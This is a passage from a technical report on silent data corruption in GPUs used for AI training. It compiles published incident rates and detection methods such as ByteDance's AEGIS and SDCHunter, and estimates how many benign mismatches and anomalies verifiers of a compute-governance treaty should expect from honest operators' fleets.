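Engineers may find mainly lasting defects because those are easier to detect. This bias could affect the results of Zheng and colleagues, who accepted a GPU as defective only after reproducing its errors. It is less of a concern for AEGIS, which would also report a one-off error if it fell within a calculation being checked. AEGIS found no such errors in 35 million GPU-hours, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.09 per million GPU-hours. That limit covers only the calculations AEGIS checked, some of which it only sampled. One-off upsets probably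 do occur on GPUs, but they make up at most a small minority of the cases in published training records.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) simulates SDC by flipping random bits in 100,000 values at 1% of training steps, and assumes that a fault in one calculation does not carry over to the next. This is a reasonable way to study how an error spreads through a model, but it poorly represents how errors are distributed across a fleet, where a few GPUs produce nearly all of them.

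Software bugs can also look like SDC. AEGIS once raised an alarm even though the hardware was fine, because ByteDance's training program had read invalid data and written outside its allotted memory.

### Traits of a defective GPU

Zheng and colleagues collected 23 SDC-defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and tested them in detail. Thirteen had disrupted a training job, and the other ten had given wrong answers when engineers tested them with real training workloads.

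Several of the 13 at first looked like software problems. In one job, a GPU made an error while counting how much data to send to each part of the model. The program crashed some steps later, with a message about mismatched array sizes that pointed to correct code. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. Six had spikes in the training loss, at different steps, and the other four ran normally. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same step in every run.

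The defects varied in location. Zheng and colleagues recorded which kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) first showed an error on each device. Matrix multiplication and the routine that handles models built from many specialist sub-networks were each first on four GPUs. Attention, the operation that relates words in a text to each other, was first on three, and six other kernels were each first on two.

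Zheng and colleagues then examined the four GPUs that got matrix multiplication wrong. Nvidia GPUs have general-purpose arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, and separate tensor cores for multiplying matrices. All four GPUs made errors in their CUDA cores at 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and two of them also made errors in some tensor core formats. None made errors in the two 16-bit formats, which are usually used to train language models. The researchers suggest that high-precision units fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors.

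Lei and colleagues found a GPU with roughly the opposite fault. It produced errors only when one tensor core multiplied matrices in a 16-bit format, while the general-purpose units beside it computed the same inputs correctly. Too few devices have been examined to know which part of a GPU is most likely to corrupt data. A chip that passes a verifier's test in one number format may still corrupt data in another.

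Whether a fault causes an error can also depend on the numbers being multiplied. Zheng and colleagues tested three GPUs with 32-bit matrix multiplication. Two gave wrong results for inputs of every size, but the third failed only for inputs within certain ranges. Its errors were also less than 0.001, small enough for later steps of a training run to absorb easily. One of the other two got every 64-bit multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal.

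Error rates differ enormously between devices. When engineers replayed the workload that had raised the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong answer every time, while others did so about once in a hundred million replays. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the errors to one matrix multiplication, repeated it 920,000 times and saw three different wrong answers. They put the error rate at two in a billion. Three errors in 920,000 repetitions would be about three in a million, so their figure cannot be per repetition and is probably per number in the output.

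Error rates also vary widely between servers, and errors come in bursts. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed SDC tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, and overwrote the faulty server's results with the correct ones after every stage so errors could not accumulate. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the attention stage were wrong. The mildest server that made errors made them in just one stage, where only a few values in a quadrillion were wrong. Three servers made no errors during this test. On two servers that they plotted over time, most steps had no errors and a few had many.

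Silent data corruption (SDC) does not show up in a GPU's health data. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no unusual clock speeds or temperatures, no difference in performance counters or status registers, and no relation between SDC and the number of memory errors ECC counted. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much the same data. If an operator blamed a mismatch on SDC, a verifier with the full health record would probably find nothing in it to support or refute the claim.

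An honest operator could hand over a faulty chip and still fail to prove that it was faulty. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. The manufacturer may be unable to confirm a fault either. Google sends back fewer than 10% of its defective chips for detailed analysis, choosing the ones most worth studying. Vendors could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the returned chips, and another 7% were damaged on the way.

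The two ByteDance studies differ on whether ECC-protected memory caused SDC. Zheng and colleagues say that it was not a source in their cases. Lei and colleagues report that a GPU saved a number in HBM and later read it back with one bit changed, without any ECC error. ECC should repair a single flipped bit, so they suspect that the protection failed. The bit may instead have changed on its way to or from the memory, outside the part that ECC covers.

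### What the wrong results look like

Engineers rarely get to see which values a faulty GPU corrupted, so Tung, Huang and colleagues at Nvidia simulated faults in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They took the circuit design of a data center GPU, reduced to two of its processing blocks, and fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. They then ran a small test program and compared the resulting memory with that of a fault-free run. Repeating this for many faults and 63 test programs took more than three million hours of simulator time.

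About 25,000 combinations of fault and program ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 ended in a hang or a detected error. A GPU with a lasting defect may therefore also crash or log errors, so a verifier could receive several types of alarm from the same chip. The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values, which Tung and colleagues sorted as follows.

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
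| Zero where there should have been a number | 50.68% |
| An ordinary-looking but incorrect number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Corruption rarely produces NaN or infinity, the values that training software usually checks for, which helps explain why so few of ByteDance's incidents were visible. One incident can corrupt thousands of values, so well over 1% of incidents should produce at least one NaN. ByteDance's three visible failures in 18 incidents are consistent with this.

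The large share of zeros is less certain to carry over to real programs. Tung and colleagues attribute it mainly to faults in control circuits, which prevent a calculation and leave the output memory unchanged. That memory started as zeros in the simulation, but in a real program it might hold results from an earlier step, and the same fault would then produce a plausible old number. The simulation also covers only permanently stuck points and leaves out the timing defects that probably cause many of the rarer errors in the field.

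Fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking wrong numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier reports on CPUs. The flipped bits were more often among the less significant digits than in the exponent, which sets a number's overall size, so most of these errors are small. An error in the exponent can be huge, however. Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a flipped bit that turns 3.141 into 3,248.

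The errors are also regularly spaced. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and threads in the same position in different groups share the same circuits. In the simulation, wrong values tended to recur every 2, 4, 8 or 16 places in memory, depending on the faulty part. On real hardware, ByteDance's GPU with the bad tensor core produced wrong values in runs of four, at regular intervals along both sides of the output matrix. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced one case of SDC to 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion in the model, that jumped by more than ten million. Patterns like these could help a verifier recognize a broken circuit, if someone saves the output of the faulty step before later steps spread the errors to other values.

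How much an error harms the model depends on where it occurs. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the values that determine what a model attends to barely changed the training loss at first, but led to the largest differences by the end of training. Errors elsewhere often caused a bigger jump that then faded. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect on real faulty servers, where the training loss stayed close to that of the healthy server while the model's parameters drifted away from the correct ones. A developer can therefore train on a defective GPU for weeks and see nothing wrong with the result.

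### Incidents per million GPU-hours

Three published records give both a number of SDC events and enough information to work out the GPU-hours:

ByteDance: 18 incidents ÷ 35 million GPU-hours = 0.51 per million GPU-hours

Llama 3: 6 interruptions ÷ 21.2 million GPU-hours = 0.28 per million GPU-hours

Meta's later job: 37 interruptions ÷ 57 million GPU-hours = 0.65 per million GPU-hours

The 57 million is an estimate, and the 37 interruptions include NaN errors. The table also counts defective devices, which give a different picture.

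| Record | What counts as an event | Events per million GPU-hours | Defective devices | Devices per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, all incidents | Corruption confirmed by AEGIS | 0.51 | 13 GPUs | 0.37 |
| Lei and colleagues, visible incidents | Training failure | 0.09 | At most 3 GPUs | At most 0.09 |
| Llama 3 | Interruption | 0.28 | Not published | – |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruption | 0.65 | 7 servers | 0.12 |

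The event rates are closer than one would expect from their different definitions. ByteDance counts every corruption that AEGIS caught, whether or not training went wrong, while Meta counts only those that stopped a job. Under Meta's definition, ByteDance's rate would be 0.09, about a seventh of the rate in Meta's later job.

Most of this gap disappears when one counts defective devices instead of incidents. Each of Meta's seven servers interrupted the job about five times on average, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. AEGIS identifies the GPU as soon as it confirms an error, so ByteDance had fewer than 1.4 incidents per defective GPU. The rate of detected defective devices was at most 0.09 per million GPU-hours at ByteDance and 0.12 at Meta, which is practically the same. The number of incidents per defective chip depends heavily on how quickly the operator removes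 the chip.

All these counts are small. If the events were independent, Llama 3's six interruptions would be consistent with a true rate of 0.1 to 0.6 per million GPU-hours, and ByteDance's 18 incidents with a rate of 0.3 to 0.8, so the two could have the same underlying rate. The counts are probably also too low. Meta would have missed defective GPUs that never stopped the job, and AEGIS checks only part of the computation. AEGIS missed a fourteenth faulty GPU whose error fell outside the part it checks, and ByteDance's engineers later found that GPU by other means.

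ByteDance's rate also fell over time, with 13 of the 18 incidents occurring in the first half of the deployment. Lei and colleagues credit the removal of faulty GPUs, which is plausible, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

Zheng and colleagues report a total of 40 SDC-defective GPUs, but not the size of the fleet or the hours it ran, so a rate cannot be calculated from their count. ByteDance uses their system alongside other SDC detection tools, and some of the 40 GPUs may be among those AEGIS found.

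### One device in a thousand, one event every week or two

Meta says on its engineering blog that silent data corruption (SDC) now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. In its Gemini report, as reprinted by HackerNoon, Google describes SDC as extremely rare but expects it to affect training "every week or two".

Google's figure of one event every one to two weeks is the rate it expected for one very large job, not a count of observed events. The job ran on TPU v4 supercomputers of 4,096 chips each, but Google did not say how many. The rate would be 0.4 to 0.7 events per million chip-hours if the job used two supercomputers, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it used four. Both ranges fit the records from ByteDance and Meta.

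Meta's figure is a share of devices, with no period given. Mitra and colleagues report a similar share over the chips' lifetime, finding that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centers cause SDC. The share ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine and showed no clear improvement in newer generations. They consider it a lower limit because their tests miss some defective chips.

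A share of devices becomes a rate of events once one knows how often a defective device makes a mistake. Google measured this for AI accelerators by adding checks to thousands of training workloads. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days of continuous running. For a fleet with one such chip in every thousand:

0.001 × 916 wrong outputs per million chip-hours = 0.9 per million chip-hours

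The calculated rate is within a factor of about three of the observed rates, which is as close as one could expect. The calculation treats every defective chip as typical, although the worst ones make far more errors than the median. It also assumes that all defective chips are already faulty and that nobody has removed any.

The number of newly discovered defective GPUs is harder to reconcile with a defect rate of one in a thousand. If ByteDance's rate of 0.37 defective GPUs per million GPU-hours continued for a year, 0.33% of GPUs would be found defective, more than three times the share Google found over a chip's lifetime. Meta's rate gives 0.11% a year if one GPU in each faulty server was defective.

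A backlog may explain part of the difference, since a new detection system quickly finds the defective chips already in the fleet. If roughly 10,000 GPUs did most of the work that AEGIS monitored, 35 million GPU-hours is about five months, and 13 defective devices is 1.3 per thousand, close to the shares that Google and Meta report. But the second half of the deployment still had five incidents. If each came from a newly discovered defective GPU, that would be about 0.25% a year, so a backlog probably does not explain the whole difference. GPUs in constant training may also fail more often than the average data center chip, and Google's tests may miss many defective chips. For GPUs that constantly train large models, one in a thousand is better treated as a rough, possibly low, yearly rate than as a lifetime total.

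## Checking declared work by recomputation, and the mismatches faulty chips cause

A GPU that corrupts data silently looks healthy in its logs, so a verifier would usually discover the fault only by repeating some of the GPU's work. Verifiers would repeat work anyway, to catch false declarations. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an oversight body would arrange reruns of declared work. If its checks could not give enough assurance, operators would have to power off their chips, so an unexplained mismatch could lead to a shutdown.

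### How the check works

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to collect the evidence, and Baker and colleagues describe how to rerun the work. Together, their proposals give a check with four steps:

1. The operator keeps the inputs, code, settings and outputs of each job. For a training run, these include the checkpoints saved along the way.
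2. Devices on the data center's outside connections compute a hash of the data passing through and send the verifier only the hash. A hash is a short string that changes completely if one bit of the data changes, and nobody can work back from it to the data.
3. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the data behind them to a secure facility, which computes the hashes again to confirm that the operator has not altered the records.
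4. Trusted hardware repeats the computation from the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output.

To check a model that answers customers, the verifier would rerun a random sample of prompts. To check a training run, it would pick two consecutive checkpoints and train from the first to the second.

The number of samples needed does not depend on how much work the operator does. If the operator falsifies a share p of its records, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

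1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A verifier that checks 3,200 sampled records has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of their records, assuming every false record fails the check. Treating one failure as proof of cheating also requires every honest record to pass, but defective chips cause some honest records to fail.

No rival states yet share the trusted hardware that the last step needs. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead use identical chips without trusting them, while monitoring everything that goes in and out of them, or emulate the chips in software.

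### Why healthy chips disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504. A chip that adds 65,504 and −65,504 and then adds 1 gets 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result, −65,503, to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and one from real hardware. When two healthy GPUs of different types multiplied the same two short lists of numbers, an A100 got the correct answer, 0.0020, and an L40S got 0.

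The order can also change between runs on the same GPU, because in some operations thousands of threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Such operations have become rare when models answer requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that Nvidia GPUs gave identical results every time unless the software used them.

Batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together, matters more. Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication chooses its method according to the size of the matrices, so a larger batch can change the order of additions. In the same experiments, a request's results often changed with the number of other requests in its batch but never with their content. A verifier who reran one customer's request alone could get different digits than an honest operator did, so the verifier would have to rerun the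 request in a batch of the same size.

Training adds another cause of mismatches. The GPUs in a job regularly sum their gradients, the corrections each GPU has calculated for the model, and the communication software chooses the order of this sum based on the state of the network. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card or a drop in bandwidth can make the software change its method, which slightly changes the training loss. A broken network card can therefore cause a mismatch even when every GPU computes correctly.

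The number of GPUs also affects the result, which makes it harder for a verifier to check a 10,000-GPU job on a few dozen GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training on 64 and on 128 GPUs, the change in scale altered the loss more than a defective GPU did.

### What exact repetition takes

ByteDance has removed these differences from its training. Its software fixes the random seeds, turns off the automatic tuning that looks for the fastest method, and makes threads add to shared totals in a set order. It also locks the communication pattern so that network changes do not affect it. ByteDance keeps these settings on during ordinary training, because a replay can only match an original run that used them too. Zheng and colleagues measured a step-time difference of less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

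Making results independent of batch size can slow computation more. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one such rewrite reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%, although *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-independent kernels with minimal slowdown. ByteDance avoids the problem by replaying a job with the same inputs and nearly the same layout.

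Results can also change with the software version or the hardware. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for rechecking the outputs of AI models, fixes the GPU type, driver version and clock speed. To recheck old work, the verifier of a large fleet would need to keep old driver versions and working examples of old chips. Operators also install new drivers to fix hardware faults, and a new driver could change the digits that a healthy GPU produces.

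Badash and colleagues describe a way for a verifier to recompute work without having every type of chip. They used targeted tests to work out how the tensor cores in three Nvidia chip designs order and round their additions. They then reproduced the results on an ordinary processor, and all their large test multiplications matched exactly. The verifier needs to know only which type of GPU did the work. The method covers matrix multiplication but not the other operations in a training step. It suits small samples because ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs at this work.

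The verifier could accept small differences instead of demanding an exact match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires stored data to match exactly but allows a rounding tolerance in recomputed results. *DiFR* (2025) compares outputs statistically and can detect within 300 tokens (word fragments) that a provider is running a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer record how it rounded intermediate results so that an auditor with different hardware can round them the same way. Badash and colleagues point out that these records need a lot of storage.

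A tolerance would also let the smallest errors from defective GPUs pass, which would spare honest operators some accusations. But a dishonest operator could hide data within the same tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a replay with a tolerance leaves about 0.1 bits per token unchecked. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues therefore prefer exact matching, which would flag every error that reaches the recorded output.

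### How a defective chip fails an honest check

Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and a defective GPU gets one multiplication wrong at step 4,300. The GPUs sum their gradients at the end of that step, so the error reaches every copy of the model. By step 5,000, many of the model's parameters differ slightly from their correct values. The operator, unaware of the error, logs the checkpoint.

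If the verifier samples steps 4,000 to 5,000, it starts from a correct checkpoint and ends with a different model from the one in the log. The two models' hashes differ as much as if the operator had trained something else. Steps 5,000 to 6,000 pass because the verifier starts from the logged checkpoint, which already contains the error. A single corruption therefore causes a mismatch only in the stretch where it occurred.

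Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a small language model while it trained for 1,000 steps. With fixed random seeds, a run without faults matched its reference exactly. With faults, the parameters shifted whichever kernel the errors hit, so an exact fingerprint check would have failed every faulty run, including many whose loss stayed normal. The researchers injected faults far more often than real GPUs produce them, so these runs show how errors spread but not how common they are.

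### Confirming an error with checksums and a replay

ByteDance's AEGIS system looks for errors during training with a cheap test, and then replays suspicious calculations to confirm them. For matrix multiplication, the test relies on an old identity. If A times B equals C, then

C1 = A(B1)

where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU wrote 23 instead of 22, the first row of C would add up to 42, which doesn't match the 41 calculated from A and B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by the row sums of B takes a thousandth of the multiplications that the full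 product does.

Rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. When Lei and colleagues summed outputs that the GPU had already rounded to 16 bits, rounding noise hid the errors they had injected. They fixed this by summing the 32-bit values that the GPU holds before that final rounding.

If the gap exceeds a threshold, AEGIS saves the affected row, recomputes it when the GPU is next idle, and reports corruption only if the two results differ in any bit. Rounding noise alone should therefore not cause a report. The recomputation seems to run on the same GPU, which works for intermittent faults, but a GPU that made exactly the same error twice might pass. A verifier should therefore repeat the work on another chip.

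AEGIS also checks calculations that training software already repeats. To save memory, the software throws away some intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS computes a fingerprint of each version by combining the bits of all its values, and the two fingerprints should be identical. This method caught 12 of the 18 confirmed incidents.

Such a simple fingerprint can miss two errors that cancel out. Xia and colleagues reduce that risk by adding a second fingerprint that takes each value's position into account. But a cheater could probably adjust other values to make both fingerprints match, so a verifier would need cryptographic hashes.

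AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%. It applied the checksums to only a sample of calculations to keep the slowdown that low. In tests with full checking of matrix multiplication, the slowdown was at most 2.6%.

### The 21 outlier warnings

AEGIS has a separate warning for cases that are not strong enough to trigger a replay. It compares the checksum gaps of GPUs doing equivalent work and flags any that are far out of line, for instance a million times larger than the level that 90% of the GPUs stay below. This produced 21 warnings at ByteDance:

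| Warnings | What Lei and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 11 | GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce |
| 6 | One GPU, flagged repeatedly over a month, whose fault diagnostic tools could not reproduce |
| 3 | Different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are normal |
| 1 | No explanation given |

Three warnings were probably false. The total would be ten if the GPU with six warnings was healthy and the unexplained warning was also false. Between 14% and 48% of the warnings were therefore false alarms, even though ByteDance's engineers had full access to the machines and the code. Reports confirmed by replay were more reliable. Lei and colleagues describe only one that did not come from faulty hardware, and it was caused by the software bug mentioned earlier.

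ByteDance also periodically reran whole training jobs to look for faults that AEGIS had missed, and the loss stayed the same across runs. This is probably the best published evidence that a healthy fleet with deterministic settings would pass a recomputation check, although comparing the loss is a weaker test than comparing every parameter.

### Finding the faulty GPU among thousands

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, starts when a visible problem appears, such as a sudden jump in the loss. Large training jobs use many groups of GPUs, each working on a full copy of the model. In its first phase, SDCHunter divides the groups into two halves, gives both halves the same data, and replays fewer than 100 steps from the last checkpoint. It then compares fingerprints of the values that GPUs pass along within each group. A group whose fingerprints differ from its counterpart's is suspect.

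When two groups produce different results, SDCHunter can run a third copy of the computation on spare machines to determine which group is wrong. ByteDance then removes the suspect group and restarts the job, usually within an hour. In the second phase, the system replays the bad step on the suspect group and a healthy one, and compares their fingerprints layer by layer. The first difference identifies the GPU, and engineers confirm the fault by replaying the same work on it many times.

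SDCHunter found 91% of the faults the researchers injected. It also found every defective GPU in their comparison, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison included only GPUs they had already confirmed as defective.

In a dispute, every replica in SDCHunter's first phase would belong to the accused operator, so the tie-breaking copy would have to run on hardware the verifier trusts.

Close inspection can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors, perhaps because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations. An inspector who connects extra instruments to a suspect chip could therefore make it harder to confirm an honest operator's explanation that a hardware fault caused the mismatch.

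### Vendor diagnostics

Running the manufacturer's own tests on a chip may not settle a dispute, because the tests can miss faults. Lei and colleagues ran them on eight machines that had corrupted data in the past. The tests took hours and found faults in only two. AEGIS found all eight when the engineers ran a training task ten times on each machine.

Other engineers at ByteDance had reported that vendor tests found about 70% of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues think their own result was lower because all eight machines had passed strict tests before entering service, so the easily detected faults were already gone. Zheng and colleagues found that the vendor's tools caught 30% of their defective GPUs.

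A clean test result is therefore weak evidence against an operator. If healthy GPUs always pass and faulty ones pass six times out of eight, a pass lowers the odds that a GPU is faulty by only a quarter.

Salpekar and colleagues describe a different test, used at Meta, which runs the same deterministic training job on many individual servers and compares the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. A verifier could adopt this test fairly easily, since it needs no secret data from the operator and no cooperation from the chip's maker. The test would still miss faults that appear only with the operator's own model.

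### How many mismatches to expect

The number of mismatches that defective chips would cause in an honest fleet can be estimated as

benign mismatches = n × q × r

where n is the number of samples, q is the share of chips in service that are defective, and r is the chance that a sample computed on a defective chip contains an error. This estimate is an inference, because nobody has published mismatch counts from a recomputation check.

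The share q depends on how often chips become defective and how long they stay in service afterwards. ByteDance found 0.37 defective GPUs per million GPU-hours. If each one runs for 30 days (720 hours) before anyone removes it, then

q = 0.37 ÷ 1,000,000 × 720 = 0.00027, or 0.027%

With 100,000 samples, the result depends heavily on r:

r = 100%: 100,000 × 0.00027 × 1 = 27 mismatches

r = 1%: 100,000 × 0.00027 × 0.01 = 0.3 mismatches

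The true r could be far outside this range, because defective chips fail at very different rates. The median rate in Google's tests was one error every 45 days, which would give a one-hour sample an r of about 0.1%. The average is probably higher than the median, because a few very bad chips produce most of the errors. If one defective chip in ten failed every time and the rest almost never did, r would be 10%, and the verifier would see about three mismatches.

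In the earlier example of a verifier with 3,200 samples, an honest operator would have a 57% chance of at least one mismatch if r were 100%, but less than 1% if r were 1%. A rule that treats any mismatch as a violation is safe only if defective chips rarely spoil a sample.

The formula also assumes that each sample ran on one chip. A stretch of training may involve thousands, and an error on any of them would cause a mismatch. If each sample used 1,000 chips and r were 1% for each defective chip, about 2.7 of every 1,000 samples would mismatch. Checking training runs should therefore produce many more benign mismatches per sample than checking answers to individual prompts.

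An operator can lower q by finding defective chips sooner. Removing them after three days instead of 30 would cut the expected number of mismatches by 90%. Testing would also need to continue after chips enter service. In ByteDance's records, testing before deployment caught only 25% of SDC cases, and 40% appeared about a year after the GPUs entered service.

### Telling a fault from a false declaration

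A faulty GPU tends to fail again, as Meta's seven bad servers did, so a verifier can start by checking which chips produced the mismatches. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, the 27 mismatches in the example would come from only about three GPUs. If an operator had declared the wrong model, mismatches should appear wherever that model ran. But this comparison needs a record of which chip did which work, which the operator keeps. Forbidden work done on only a few chips would also produce mismatches on just those chips.

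The size of the error also helps distinguish tampering from hardware faults. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which an operator joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. Only the stretch containing the join fails the check, and a single hardware error leaves the same pattern. But joining two unrelated models would change most parameters by large amounts, while a hardware error usually changes them only slightly. Baker and colleagues suggest testing every stretch for abrupt jumps in the parameters, which takes little compute. Hardware errors can cause jumps too, as in Meta's case of 32 corrupted parameters, so the verifier should also check how many values jumped.

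The location of the wrong values can be the best evidence of a fault, since a broken circuit tends to leave the regularly spaced errors that Tung and colleagues simulated. But the pattern is visible only in the output of the faulty calculation, and a checkpoint saved hundreds of steps later no longer contains it. Recording more along the way slows the work. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 4.3% when they fingerprinted the data that GPUs exchange, 37% when they did so after every layer, and 684% after every kernel. An operator could probably keep only the first of these running all the time, and it would usually identify the GPU but not the calculation that went wrong.

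Finally, the verifier can repeat the disputed work on several chips. The table shows what each outcome likely means, inferred from how the faults behave.

| Who reproduces the declared result | Likely explanation | What the verifier could do next |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted hardware, on a second try | The verifier's own chip made an error | Test the verifier's chip |
| Only the GPU that did the work | Lasting defect in that GPU | Remove it and recheck its other work |
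| All of the operator's GPUs, but not the trusted hardware | Different software or layout, or undeclared code | Match the settings and repeat |
| No chip | Rare intermittent fault, or a false declaration | Check more work from the same GPU and the same job |

The last outcome is the hardest to resolve, and honest operators will sometimes face it. At one replay per second, a GPU that fails once in a hundred million replays would take about three years to repeat its error. Even a GPU that fails often may not make the same error twice, so the declared result might never reappear. The verifier would then have to compare the number of unexplained mismatches with the number expected from an honest fleet of the same size.

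## Estimating yearly benign anomalies in 100,000 governed chips

A verifier can estimate how many benign anomalies to expect from an honest fleet for every warning sign, not only for recomputation mismatches. Take a fleet of 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. For any one sign,

anomalies per year = chips × hours × sum over all faults of (fault rate × chance that the fault raises the sign)

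At 876 million GPU-hours a year, a fault that happens once per million GPU-hours and raises the sign half the time adds 438 anomalies.

Operators have measured many of the fault rates, but the chances that a fault produces an anomaly are mostly assumptions, so every yearly total is an inference. The low, central and high values below describe a fleet that mainly runs large training jobs.

### Gaps in the usage record

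When a training job stops, every chip in it has a gap in its usage record. Meta's two large jobs had 12.0 and 19.7 interruptions per million GPU-hours:

12.0 × 876 = 10,500 interruptions a year, or 29 a day

19.7 × 876 = 17,300 interruptions a year, or 47 a day

Pooling the two records gives about 14 per million GPU-hours, or 12,300 a year, which is the central value. The high value is 29,200 a year, based on one failure every 18 minutes in a single job on 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar et al.).

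### Chips that do not answer

The number of chips silent at a given moment differs from the number that fall silent over a year. Cui and colleagues put the availability of Delta's H100 servers at 99.3%, which would mean about 700 silent chips at any moment in a fleet of 100,000. But Delta's reported downtime suggests that only about 0.2% are unavailable, which would mean about 200 silent chips.

A planning estimate by the research group Epoch AI falls in between. Its *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes 20 server failures an hour in a cluster of a million GPUs and a pessimistic one day to replace each server, so 480 servers would be out at once. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 48 servers, or 384 GPUs, would be out.

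ByteDance's two long jobs are the closest match for the yearly count, because each incident led the system to remove at least one server. Together they had 223 incidents in 27.6 million GPU-hours, or 8.1 per million, which gives about 7,100 a year for 100,000 chips. The longer job's rate alone gives 6,000. The high value, 29,700, comes from the less reliable of Meta's two research clusters. These figures assume that a removed server always stops answering and that the verifier always notices. The first assumption is probably too strong, because the operators of Lablup's cluster also excluded slow servers that were still running.

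If each of the 7,100 incidents silenced one eight-GPU server for a day, about 155 chips would be silent at any moment. For the other estimate of 700 to be right, servers would have to be silent for four and a half days on average. Delta's repairs were far shorter on average, so 700 is probably too high for a well-run training fleet unless broken servers wait a long time for parts.

### Chips with a new serial number

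Operators replaced a total of eight GPUs in about 13.5 million GPU-hours across Delta, the *DumpsterCluster* fleet and Lablup's cluster, or 0.59 per million GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 520 replacements a year, with a low estimate of 230 and a high estimate of 1,300. The low estimate divides Delta's six replacements by more GPU-hours than its chips actually ran, and the high estimate is based on Lablup's single replacement.

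### Failed attestation and the added processor

A governed chip might carry a guarantee processor, the small checking processor in the flexHEG design. Nobody has run one in a data center, so its failure rate is unknown. The most similar existing part is probably the GSP, which also runs its own firmware and responds to outside requests. A hung GSP usually disables the GPU until someone resets it, and a hung guarantee processor would presumably stop the chip from sending attestations.

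Llama 3's record gives 0.8 GSP interruptions per million GPU-hours, and Delta's H100s logged 1.4 GSP errors:

0.8 × 876 = 700 failures a year

1.4 × 876 = 1,230 failures a year

Lablup's B200s had one GSP timeout, which would scale to about 1,300 a year across 100,000 chips. The close agreement is weak evidence, since the Delta and Lablup rates rest on four events in total.

Delta's older A100s had 401 GSP errors per million GPU-hours, a rate that would produce about 350,000 a year across the fleet. Most of Delta's errors were repeats from GPUs that had already failed, and counting only the jobs they hit lowers the yearly total to about 2,800. A guarantee processor would be a new design with new firmware, so its error rate in the first years might be closer to the A100's than the H100's. The high value therefore uses 2,800, but a verifier who logged every failed request separately could see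 a hundred times as many.

Old firmware on spare GPUs would add more failures. The central value assumes that half of the 520 replacement GPUs arrive with firmware the verifier no longer accepts, which adds 260 failures. The low value assumes none do, and the high value assumes all do. Routine updates add nothing to the estimate because it assumes the verifier accepts both the old and new versions while an update is under way. This assumption matters a lot because updates can be frequent. According to Epoch AI, Meta updated a few servers at a time and brought them back into the cluster, roughly once a day throughout Llama 3's training, so on almost any day some chips would be running different software from the rest.

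The estimate also leaves out false alarms from the enclosure itself, such as those caused by a failed pressure or light sensor. No published data can be used to estimate their rate, even as a proxy.

### Chips that compute wrong answers

ByteDance's AEGIS system found 13 SDC-defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours:

13 ÷ 35 × 876 = 325 defective GPUs a year

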